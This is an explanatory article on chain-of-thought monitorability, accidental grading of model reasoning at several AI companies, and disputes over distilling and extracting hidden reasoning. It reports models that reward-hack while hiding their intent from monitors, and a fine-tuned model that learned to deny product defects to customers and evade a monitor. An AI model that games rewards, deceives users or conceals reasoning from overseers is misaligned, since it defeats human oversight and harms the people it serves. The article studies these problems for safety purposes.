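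### Why developers try not to grade reasoning

Suppose a model earns a point for any program that passes the tests. Cheating always passes, and an honest program passes 40% of the time. The developer then takes a point away whenever a monitor finds a plan to cheat in the reasoning:

| Attempt | Points from the tests | Penalty | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats and writes the plan down | 1 | −1 | 0 |
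| Cheats without writing the plan down | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Works honestly | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

Before the penalty, cheating earned the same reward whether or not the model wrote out its plan, so training did not discourage writing it. With the penalty, cheating without mentioning it earns the most. But if honest work passes as often as cheating, unmentioned cheating earns no more than honest work. Training can also teach the model to omit its plans only if it sometimes does so by chance, because reinforcement learning strengthens only what already appears in the model's attempts.

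*Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation* (2025), by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, tested this. Directly penalising reward hacking in the chain of thought led models to hide their intent and carry on hacking, according to a summary by Lewis-Lim and colleagues. Baker and colleagues also found that a monitor does substantially better when it can read the reasoning, so the penalty damaged a useful safeguard. Later that year, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several AI companies and other organisations warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that monitorability may be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

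Google published figures from a run of its own in October 2026. A penalty for reward hacking had reached a model's reasoning by accident, and Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the outcome as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes there. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and not part of any production model. Over the course of training, three things changed:

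- Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent.
- Features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there would be 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks not mentioned in the reasoning would have increased from about 11 to about 46, while those mentioned somewhere in it would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the model by the words it used would have concluded that cheating had dropped by more than half, when it had probably increased.

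In a comparable run where the reward no longer took the reasoning into account, the model mentioned hacks about as often throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention hacks less often. But it is still one small run, and even at the end the model mentioned almost two thirds of its hacks.

### Reasoning graded by accident

Anthropic had an accident similar to Google's. In April 2026, it disclosed that a technical error had exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error had gone unnoticed for a long time and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

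The AI safety organisation Redwood Research criticised Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, which lists two more cases. A separate error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. The case involving the older Opus 4 seems to have happened because Anthropic hadn't decided whether it wanted to avoid grading the reasoning at all.

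Redwood Research argues that the 8% error was easy to find, because someone who looked at 100 random samples of exactly what the reward function received would probably have noticed it. The chance that at least one of those samples was exposed is about 99.98% (1 − 0.92<sup>100</sup>), but it falls to about 1% for an error that affects 0.01% of samples. A better test for rare errors is to change only the reasoning in an episode and check whether the reward changes. Redwood Research estimates that a reasonably reliable process would have taken one person a couple of weeks.

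The disclosure doesn't show how much harm the error did. A reward function can receive the reasoning without using it, so the reasoning may have been graded in fewer than 8% of episodes. Redwood Research says the error significantly reduces its confidence in Claude's reasoning as a guide to any intent to misbehave. But Ryan Greenblatt, one of its researchers, doubts that these accidents are the main problem. Greenblatt guesses that Claude writes down noticeably less of its reasoning than OpenAI's models do, largely because it doesn't separate thinking sharply from answering. Rewards for good answers would then shape the thinking as well. Anthropic's case that its models were safe relied little on monitoring their reasoning, which limits the immediate damage.

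The same article applauded OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning away from the reward. But in May 2026, OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reported that a new automated system had found accidentally graded reasoning in the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, two smaller "mini" models and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 was unaffected. OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability, but said it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

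OpenAI had shown a draft to outside researchers, who published their assessment as Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. It weighs three kinds of evidence:

- **The graders' scores.** Letting a grader read the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the rewards it gave.
- **The models' monitorability.** The score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected.
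- **Deliberate grading.** In separate experiments, various amounts of grading failed to change various properties of the reasoning. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models.

Together these make a large, general loss of monitorability unlikely, but a narrow one might not have shown up in any of the three. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. Suppose the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of those scored attempts, or 15 in every million of all attempts, and the grader penalized only the attempts that mentioned it. The model might learn to stop mentioning such goals while the rest of its reasoning, and so its monitorability score, stayed the same.

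The comparison of graders is too coarse to rule this out. Two graders that can't read the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time because their prompts differ slightly, so an extra 1% of disagreement would be hard to notice. The amount of training matters too. OpenAI keeps it secret, but Redwood Research supposes it might have been ten trillion tokens. If the grader saw 1.5% of them and the reasoning changed its verdict on 1% of those, 1.5 billion tokens would be affected, possibly more than in almost any published experiment on how fast grading damages reasoning.

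Redwood Research puts the chance that the grading suppressed mentions of dangerous goals, or did something similarly worrying, at around 3%. It says OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have caused. Even in that case, the reasoning would probably still reveal a harmful action as the model planned it, but developers would lose early evidence that the model had bad goals. The assessment depends on trusting OpenAI, which made several claims without publishing the support for them. The post would be "absolutely not convincing" to a reader who suspected the company of selective reporting.

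### Does imitation have a similar cost?

Fine-tuning on traces teaches a model what reasoning is supposed to look like, although it doesn't penalise the model for admitting anything. OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes models on the outputs of earlier ones, and Redwood Research warns that this could pass on unmonitorable reasoning. Redwood thinks this may well matter more than the small amount of accidental grading. The traces that prepare a model for reinforcement learning could cause a similar problem if the model that wrote them did some of its reasoning without writing it down.

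Fine-tuning on traces from a perfectly monitorable model might also do harm. One reader of the review suggested that it could teach a model that its thinking should look nice, when the model would otherwise have learned to write openly about misconduct. The reader guessed that this matters little if the fine-tuning comes before reinforcement learning. The worry applies most to deliberative alignment, which trains a model on reasoning that cites and follows a policy.

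Direct evidence on imitation mostly concerns controllability. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) tested 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks built from five existing sets of problems. Each task paired a problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to write only in lowercase or to add a given word to every sentence. The controllability scores were reassuringly low, ranging from 0.1% to 15.4%.

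Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions about its reasoning in 2.7% of cases and instructions about its final answers in 61.9%, according to the research paper behind the announcement. This gap suggests that the models weren't simply bad at following instructions. They often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring them raised the scores only slightly.

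Larger open models had somewhat more control over their reasoning than smaller ones, and all of them had less when they reasoned for longer. Reinforcement learning also seemed to reduce control, which fell by more than a factor of ten during one run that trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on mathematics. OpenAI concluded that models' control over their reasoning was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring for now, though it didn't know why control was so low or whether it would stay low.

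Eight months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) was less reassuring. It examines pretraining, model architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data, using controllability and how much a model can do without a chain of thought as stand-ins for monitorability. It finds that both model-generated data and reinforcement learning can increase controllability.

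The two findings on reinforcement learning are opposite, but both may be true, because the March result came from one small model trained on one subject, and a method that can raise controllability needn't always do so. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest a possible explanation for the finding on model-generated data. Models control their answers far better than their reasoning, so a model that learns to write its reasoning more like an answer might gain some of the same control. This is a guess, and testing it would require an experiment that varied only the style of the traces.

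Models with more control over their reasoning can be more or less monitorable, depending on the kind of control. In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) found that models better at adding information to their reasoning or changing its style tended to be more monitorable, while those better at leaving information out were often less so. A single controllability score combines these abilities, so a rise caused by model-generated data could be harmless or serious. A rise can also go unnoticed. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out before the March test existed, and Cheng reports that it turned out to have more control over its reasoning than any model current in October 2026.

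Ordinary fine-tuning can damage monitorability without any grading. In a harsher experiment, Haskins and others trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on invented documents. Some taught it to conceal product defects from customers, and others described a monitor that read its reasoning and a threat to shut the model down if the monitor found signs of concealment. None contained examples of disguised reasoning. When *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the experiment, the share of cases in which the model denied defects rose from 0.7% to 55.6%, and a monitor caught only 39.5% of those denials.

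No company would train on such documents deliberately, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary reasoning traces. It does show that a model can learn concealment from training text that describes it, without seeing examples. The chess experiments suggest a milder version of the problem, since the choice of fine-tuning data affected whether the model's later reasoning still matched its chosen move. So far, there is good evidence that penalising reasoning makes it a worse record of what the model does. Training a model to imitate reasoning plausibly does this too, but nobody has measured the effect well.

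### Shorter reasoning

Developers also train models to reason in fewer tokens, which constrains the length of a trace but does not directly constrain its content. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested whether this makes the trace a worse record of what the model does. They trained three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 2,223 competition mathematics problems, using reinforcement learning with three ways of encouraging brevity.

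Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so they measured faithfulness by whether a trace helps someone predict what the model will do next. A second model received a question with the first model's answer, such as whether a certain patient has diabetes. It then predicted the first model's answer about a similar patient, once with the original reasoning and once without. If *a*<sub>no</sub> is its accuracy without the reasoning and *a*<sub>cot</sub> its accuracy with it, the faithfulness score is

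$$\frac{a_{\text{cot}} - a_{\text{no}}}{1 - a_{\text{no}}}$$

If the reasoning raises accuracy from 60% to 72%, it closes 12 of the 40 missing points and scores 30%.

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and training, but the results varied widely:

| Model | What training rewarded | Reduction in length | Faithfulness before | Faithfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
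| Olmo3-7B | Meeting a length target in the prompt | About 70% | 38.4% | About 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | Being shorter than other attempts | 75% | 32.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Being shorter than other attempts | 65% | 29.8% | 33.1% |

Faithfulness fell mostly because the trained models gave less consistent answers to the same question, not because words were missing from their reasoning. No explanation can predict an answer that changes from one attempt to the next. On the diabetes task, the original Olmo model almost always answered yes for patients with a diabetic glucose level and no for everyone else, and its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor. One version with shortened reasoning still treated glucose as the main risk, but answered yes for about half of the patients with borderline levels and a quarter of those with normal ones. The faithfulness score on that task fell from 76.7%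 to 11.8%.

Monitorability declined less. When the prompt revealed what a user wanted to hear, even very short traces usually mentioned it, and no model's score fell by more than 0.08. Scores fell further on the altered medical questions. Most models lost 0.1 or less, but Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62 under the tightest length limit. The loss was more closely related to how much training had shortened a model's traces than to their absolute length, since one model wrote longer traces than another and was still much less monitorable.

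A developer who wants to catch outside influences on a model can therefore shorten its reasoning moderately with little loss, at least on tasks like these. The experiments didn't cover agents on long tasks or student models that learn brevity by imitating compressed traces, as in *Compress-Distill*.

### Training for monitorability

Training might also make reasoning more informative. Anwar and colleagues reward a model for how much its chain of thought reveals about the output that follows. This is more general than the obvious method of rewarding the model when a monitor correctly judges it, which brought only limited and inconsistent gains in earlier work they cite.

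For each prompt, the model writes *n* chains of thought, each followed by an output. The reward for the *i*th chain of thought is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\,\log\frac{p_{ii}}{(p_{i1} + p_{i2} + \dots + p_{in})/n}$$

Here *p<sub>ik</sub>* is the probability that the model gives to the *i*th output after the *k*th chain of thought, and *L<sub>i</sub>* is the length of the *i*th output in tokens. The reward is high when the output is likely after its own chain of thought and unlikely after the others.

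A model might make two attempts at a loan decision, each ending in a single token that approves or rejects the loan. If the first trace contains arguments for approval and the second contains arguments against it, the probability of "approve" might be 0.9 after the first and 0.1 after the second. The average is 0.5, so the reward for the first trace is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If both traces contain only remarks about thinking carefully, the probability might be 0.5 after each, and the reward is log(0.5/0.5) = 0.

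The method also gives the same reward to the most informative quarter of the traces for each prompt, so training concentrates on the vague ones. It penalizes the model if its outputs after a given chain of thought move away from what they were before this training, which discourages it from developing a private code in which ordinary words take on new meanings.

Anwar and colleagues tried this on models that other training had damaged. One was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to cheat on coding tests under a penalty from a monitor, much as in Baker and colleagues' work. Another was the customer-support model that denied product defects:

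| | Coding, before | Coding, after | Customer support, before | Customer support, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with misconduct | 86.3% | 26.6% | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Share of these that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% | 39.5% | 93.1% |
| Responses with misconduct that it missed | 85% | 17% | 34% | 2% |

The last row follows from the other two. The customer support figures cover only cases in which the product had a defect. In the coding test, the share of all responses that solved the problem without cheating rose from 11.2% to 48.6%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the improvement. When the researchers rewarded length alone until the traces were about as long, the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating.

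In both cases, much of the benefit came from the model cheating less. Making outputs follow from the reasoning had this effect because a trace that honestly describes a general solution tends to lead to one. In the coding test, the monitor still missed almost two thirds of the remaining cheating.

The third damaged model was gpt-oss-120b after training to write shorter reasoning. On a science test, a judge model's rating of its traces for completeness and clarity had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The method recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length, but on AIME problems it recovered only 24%. It also helped an undamaged model, R1's 7-billion-parameter Qwen student. On three sets of harmful requests, a monitor reading part of the student's reasoning became 5 to 11 points more accurate at predicting whether the response would be safe.

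This is a form of grading the reasoning, and a strict reading of OpenAI's policy against direct pressure on the chain of thought would rule it out. Unlike the penalties that backfired, it doesn't mark down any particular content. A trace with an open plan to cheat can earn a high reward if the model then cheats as planned. The policy may therefore be broader than necessary, although a ban on all grading of the reasoning is much easier to check than a rule that allows only harmless grading. Anwar and colleagues say further work is needed to establish whether the gains survive more training or a model's attempts to get around monitoring.

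### When the reasoning leaves the text

None of these methods can recover a step that the model never needed to write. OpenAI's Astra may already leave such steps unwritten, using the recurrent depth reported in September 2026. Marcus (2026) objected in *Red Alert* to making models harder to monitor. Within days, safety researchers were saying that Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed Korbak and colleagues' warning in 2025.

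OpenAI has since acknowledged a decrease in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability. In the model's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the company says it takes the decrease very seriously. It describes monitoring as an additional layer of protection and the model's alignment as the main one.

Architecture is only part of the cause. In its November study, OpenAI found that models can do more without a chain of thought when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text better. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects more evidence of this link and asks every leading company to publish its own figures. Developers deliberately lower perplexity because doing so makes models more capable. OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought, whatever traces they learn from.

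## Who may train on a model's reasoning, and what do developers disclose?

Few people outside the leading companies can read their models' reasoning. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it hid the raw chain of thought and showed users a model-written summary. The company cited user experience, competitive advantage and its hope of monitoring the reasoning. A company that shows everyone its model's reasoning may be tempted to train that reasoning to look presentable.

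The competitive reason became clearer within months, when Muennighoff and colleagues turned an ordinary chat model into a capable reasoner with a thousand traces from Google's Gemini. Other companies were more open at first. DeepSeek showed R1's reasoning in full and let anyone train on it, and Anthropic showed the thinking of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By the middle of 2025, Anthropic and Google had also switched to summaries. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by leading American developers, describes chains of thought in its *Issue Brief* (2026) as a prime target for anyone who wants to copy a model.

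Summaries can also hide private material. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that summaries stop models from leaking memorised passwords and access keys.

### What the terms allow

OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms restrict training competing systems without permission, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne.

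OpenAI made its rules more specific on 20 November 2026, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). The new usage policy bars anyone building a substitute for OpenAI's models from using the models or their outputs to create training data or tasks, score or rank answers, or select data. It also bans attempts to extract hidden reasoning. These rules apply even to people who do any of this for someone else and train nothing themselves. Companies that resell direct access to the models now need OpenAI's approval first.

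Developers' terms of service are private contracts. Toner (2026) told the US Senate's judiciary committee in April that the distillation campaigns American companies had reported were breaches of those terms, "i.e. a contractual violation". Distillation is not in itself illegal, and a developer who trains on traces that someone else collected may never have agreed to the terms. A bill to identify and punish unauthorised distillation by foreign companies passed a US House committee unanimously in April, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from CNAS, an American national-security think tank.

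### Accusations and replies

American suspicions go back to R1 in early 2025, although DeepSeek denied having deliberately trained its base model on synthetic data.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Anthropic said it had identified each company with high confidence, mainly from technical records of the requests. CNAS relays an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. The last column below divides that estimate in proportion to the exchanges:

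| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says the company was after | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies on politically sensitive subjects | 1.4 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, computer vision and later Claude's reasoning | 32 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of tools | 122 to 325 billion |

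A third of the total would be about 8 to 21 times CNAS's figure for R1's fine-tuning set, rather than orders of magnitude larger, as CNAS argues. The companies' shares were also far from equal, and DeepSeek's was smaller than the 4.3 billion tokens it reports for R1's set. These numbers cover only the exchanges that Anthropic detected, and they don't show how many were used to train a model.

Anthropic later accused Alibaba too, alleging 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 fraudulent accounts in six weeks, as CyberScoop reports.

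Moonshot released a very large open model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026, and within days the White House accused it of large-scale distillation. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. Moonshot didn't answer CyberScoop's request for comment. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the American accusations "lack any actual evidence" and amounted to a double standard because, it said, many American companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a translation of the statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* and reads it as a flat denial that Chinese companies had distilled American models.

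On 30 September, OpenAI directly accused Moonshot of distilling its models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an effort to make its models reveal their hidden reasoning. The people behind it hadn't broken OpenAI's encryption or reached stored conversations. OpenAI attributed the core of the activity, though not all of it, to people associated with Moonshot. According to 日本時事新聞, the campaign began on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, when more than 4,000 users made 16,000 requests. OpenAI didn't count these attempts as successes. The peak came a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, so this campaign can explain very little of that model's ability, whatever earlier ones contributed.

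### What the Chinese documents describe

The Reuters review, published in November 2026, relies less on the word of the accusers. It covers more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. AsiaOne gives three examples from the papers:

- In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model.
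- In 2025, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models.
- In 2026, researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating AI agents, to help train a smaller model for that job.

Government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but don't tell companies to distil American models. The review is good evidence that training on American models' output is common in China, but weaker evidence for the accusations about hidden reasoning, since all three examples use what the models openly returned. The researchers also published this work under their own names, which suggests they didn't think they were stealing.

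### Does hiding the reasoning protect it?

If summaries taught a student as much as full traces, hiding the full ones would achieve little. OpenAI tested this in OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026. A model of the Astra class worked through programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI trained two copies of one student, the first on summaries of the reasoning and the second on the exact traces, and then gave both a little reinforcement learning. 日本時事新聞 reports the scores on two tests of cybersecurity skill:

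| Test and conditions | Trained on summaries | Trained on exact traces |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench, after | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | 30.6% | 38.4% |
| ExploitBench, after, with much less room to reason | 18.0% | 13.6% |

The first four rows allow about 520,000 tokens of reasoning, by OpenAI's weighted count, and the last allows about 16,000. At the lower limit, the student trained on summaries did better. A student that has learned to think at length may run out of tokens, just as a token limit hurt some students trained on long traces in *Compress-Distill*.

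OpenAI concludes that protecting exact traces limits how much ability a rival can copy. Javaheri and colleagues are much less confident. They argue that researchers have tested defences too early, straight after distillation, whereas any serious rival would go on to use reinforcement learning. They shared their results with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google before publication.

In the main test, one student model learned from full traces and another from approximate traces reconstructed from information that users can see. After fine-tuning, the student trained on approximate traces performed worse. After reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the gap had almost disappeared, and both students beat one that had skipped distillation. Results were similar with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers. This is probably because even an approximate trace can introduce a useful method, which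 reinforcement learning then strengthens.

The two studies don't contradict each other as much as their conclusions suggest. OpenAI's weaker student trained on the summaries themselves, while Javaheri and colleagues trained theirs on longer reconstructions. OpenAI also used only light reinforcement learning, which widened the gap on one test and narrowed it on the other. But Javaheri and colleagues had the resources for reinforcement learning only on students with up to 3 billion parameters, and they tested only mathematics. An approximate account may be enough for a school algebra problem but useless for a long attack on a browser. For now, hiding exact traces looks like a way to raise a rival's costs, but it would be risky to rely on it for more than that.

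### Traces made to teach badly

A developer could instead show the reasoning but spoil it as training data. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, do this while the model is writing. They choose each token *v* with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{\log p_T(v)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\hat{\Delta}(v)\right)$$

Here *p<sub>T</sub>*(*v*) is the model's ordinary probability for the token and τ is the temperature. The last term, Δ̂(*v*), estimates how much training on that token would harm a student, and λ sets the weight of this estimate. The developer doesn't know which model the student will be, so a small model stands in for it. Savani and colleagues make two copies of this stand-in, one slightly better at a chosen task and one slightly worse. A token gets a high Δ̂ if the worse copy assigns it a higher probability than the better copy does.

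Suppose there are three possible tokens, with τ = 1 and λ = 0.5:

| Token | Ordinary probability | Estimated harm to a student, Δ̂ | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0 | 47.6% |
| B | 39.9% | 1 | 52.2% |
| C | 0.1% | 2 | 0.2% |

The model is now slightly more likely to choose B, which is nearly as sensible as A but worse for a student model to learn from. C would harm the student most, but the model still rarely chooses it because it was very unlikely to begin with. On MMLU, a student trained on the output of a model with 72% accuracy normally reached up to 52%. When Savani and colleagues accepted a loss of about 4% in the model's accuracy, the student's accuracy fell to as low as 40%.

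Trace rewriting alters a model's reasoning after the model has generated it. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) use it either to make the reasoning worse training material or to plant a watermark, a pattern that lets the owner check later whether a suspect model learned from the reasoning. They aim to do this without harming the original model's performance.

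These methods can also make traces less useful to the people who read them. In a talk on the first method, *Antidistillation Sampling*, the speaker describes mostly reasonable reasoning with odd intrusions, such as computer protocol codes in a sum about schoolchildren's money. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes a model that still gets the right answer but degrades the steps leading to it. A student trying to learn algebra from those steps would notice the problem at once, even though a test of accuracy would not detect it. Rewriting a trace also makes it harder to use for checking an agent, because the text on the screen is no longer what the model wrote.

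Spoiled traces may not stop a determined rival either. Javaheri and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which cut the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. After reinforcement learning, the students trained on traces from the two weaker settings almost matched a student trained on clean traces. The strongest setting did lasting damage to its student, but mainly because the teacher had become so bad. Even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a company to impose on paying customers.

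### What the protections cost customers

OpenAI has put more effort into stopping leaks. In its own tests, the average success rate of attempts to extract reasoning from earlier questions fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra at its release to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The models and the protections both changed, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of either.

These protections also burden honest developers. If their software shortens or edits earlier parts of a conversation, OpenAI's system now discards the reasoning that came after the change. The model has to think again, which costs more, takes longer and can lower the quality of the answer. 日本時事新聞 adds that Anthropic, which introduced similar protections in October, reported blocking fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. That could still be almost a thousand in every million, and Anthropic charges for blocked requests. OpenAI did not publish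 how often it blocks legitimate requests.

O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects to hidden reasoning as a customer, because users pay for reasoning tokens they can't read. If a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, the customer pays for all 5,500 but sees the original text of only 500. O'Shei's more serious complaint is about safety, since the reasoning is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following orders. The developer's monitors can still read it, but customers can't, so they could miss a warning that an agent is about to delete their files.

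### Security, open research and doubt

Anthropic makes the strongest version of the security argument. It says that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so dangerous abilities spread without them, and that distillation lets Chinese companies get around American limits on chip exports. The missing safeguards are a real problem. R1's students were less safe, but DeepSeek made them itself, from its own data. Because students can fail to learn safeguards whether or not the distillation is authorised, the problem is a reason to do safety training after any distillation, as well as to stop the unauthorised kind.

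A company that spends heavily on reinforcement learning also doesn't want a competitor to avoid most of that cost by copying its model's abilities. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has copied an ability, others can freely copy it from that developer's open model.

Open researchers worry about where the line between legitimate and illegitimate distillation will be drawn. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* calls distillation from closed models an industry-standard technique that has always been a grey area. The Allen Institute for AI built its Olmo models partly on the output of closed models, and much of the training data for Nvidia's recent Nemotron models came from Chinese open ones. Elon Musk, asked in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, said that AI companies generally do this. CNAS lists Olmo 3 among the legitimate uses and reserves the term "adversarial"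 for unauthorised access on behalf of a foreign adversary. According to Quartz (2026), the White House similarly distinguishes making smaller, more efficient models from covert copying on an industrial scale. Both definitions depend on who is distilling and how they got access, although the training itself can be identical.

People disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people who know how Chinese developers work disagreed, and also credited engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that when the White House accused Moonshot, several researchers pointed out that it had offered no evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

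CNAS is convinced that distillation helps, because capable companies wouldn't keep investing in it otherwise, but concedes that nobody can measure how much. A proper test would mean training the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that no outsider has. The indirect evidence is ambiguous. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and coding than in abstract puzzles, but this could be because they copied the skills that are easiest to copy or because their developers spent limited money on the most useful skills. The evidence that Chinese companies collect American models' output at scale is therefore much stronger than the evidence of what they gain from it.

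### What developers disclose

Outsiders could judge some of these claims better if more developers published their training data. Guha and colleagues released all 1.2 million of their examples, named the teacher model that wrote the traces, and described the experiments behind each choice. Anyone can search that data for suspicious reasoning or train a different student model on it. Interconnects describes Nemotron as one of the only models with open datasets for the later stages of training.

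DeepSeek published R1's parameters, the number of examples in each subject, its filters and its costs, but not the full set of traces. OpenAI's system card for o1, like other system cards, concentrates on how the model behaves in tests, and it is far vaguer about data. It lists public data, proprietary data from partners and custom datasets developed in-house, which could describe almost any model.

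Two laws now require some disclosure. The first, the European Union's AI Act, requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. Companies have until August 2027 to do this for models that were on the market before August 2025. The template covers all stages of training and has a section on synthetic data, where developers must state whether they used AI-generated data and name the models on the market that generated it. A developer that trained on Claude's or GPT's output would have to disclose this, though one that broke the provider's terms to get the output would have a reason to omit it.

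Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems released in 2022 or later to post a general description of their training datasets, including the sources or owners, the kinds of data and the approximate number of items. Developers must also state whether they used synthetic data generation, but they don't have to explain why.

| Form of disclosure | What it reveals about reasoning data | What it can leave out |
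|---|---|---|
| Open dataset and recipe | The traces themselves, the teacher and the filters | Sometimes the attempts that the filters removed |
| Open model with a detailed report (R1) | Amounts, subjects, sources and methods | Most of the traces |
| Closed system card (o1) | Broad categories of data | Amounts, teachers, filters and traces |
| EU template | Whether AI generated any of the data, and which marketed models did | Traces, prompts, filters and the amount of reasoning data |
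| California's AB 2013 | Whether the developer used synthetic data generation, and general facts about its datasets | The name of the generating model, prompts, filters and traces |

Under the EU template, developers report the total amount of text only in wide bands, and the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. R1's fine-tuning set would be too small to notice in a total reported this way. AB 2013 defines synthetic data generation as using seed data to create artificial data with similar statistical characteristics. This definition doesn't obviously cover the attempts a model writes during reinforcement learning if they are never saved as a dataset.

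Neither law requires a developer to disclose whether it rewarded the reasoning or only the answer, so OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond both laws when they disclosed that they had accidentally graded reasoning.
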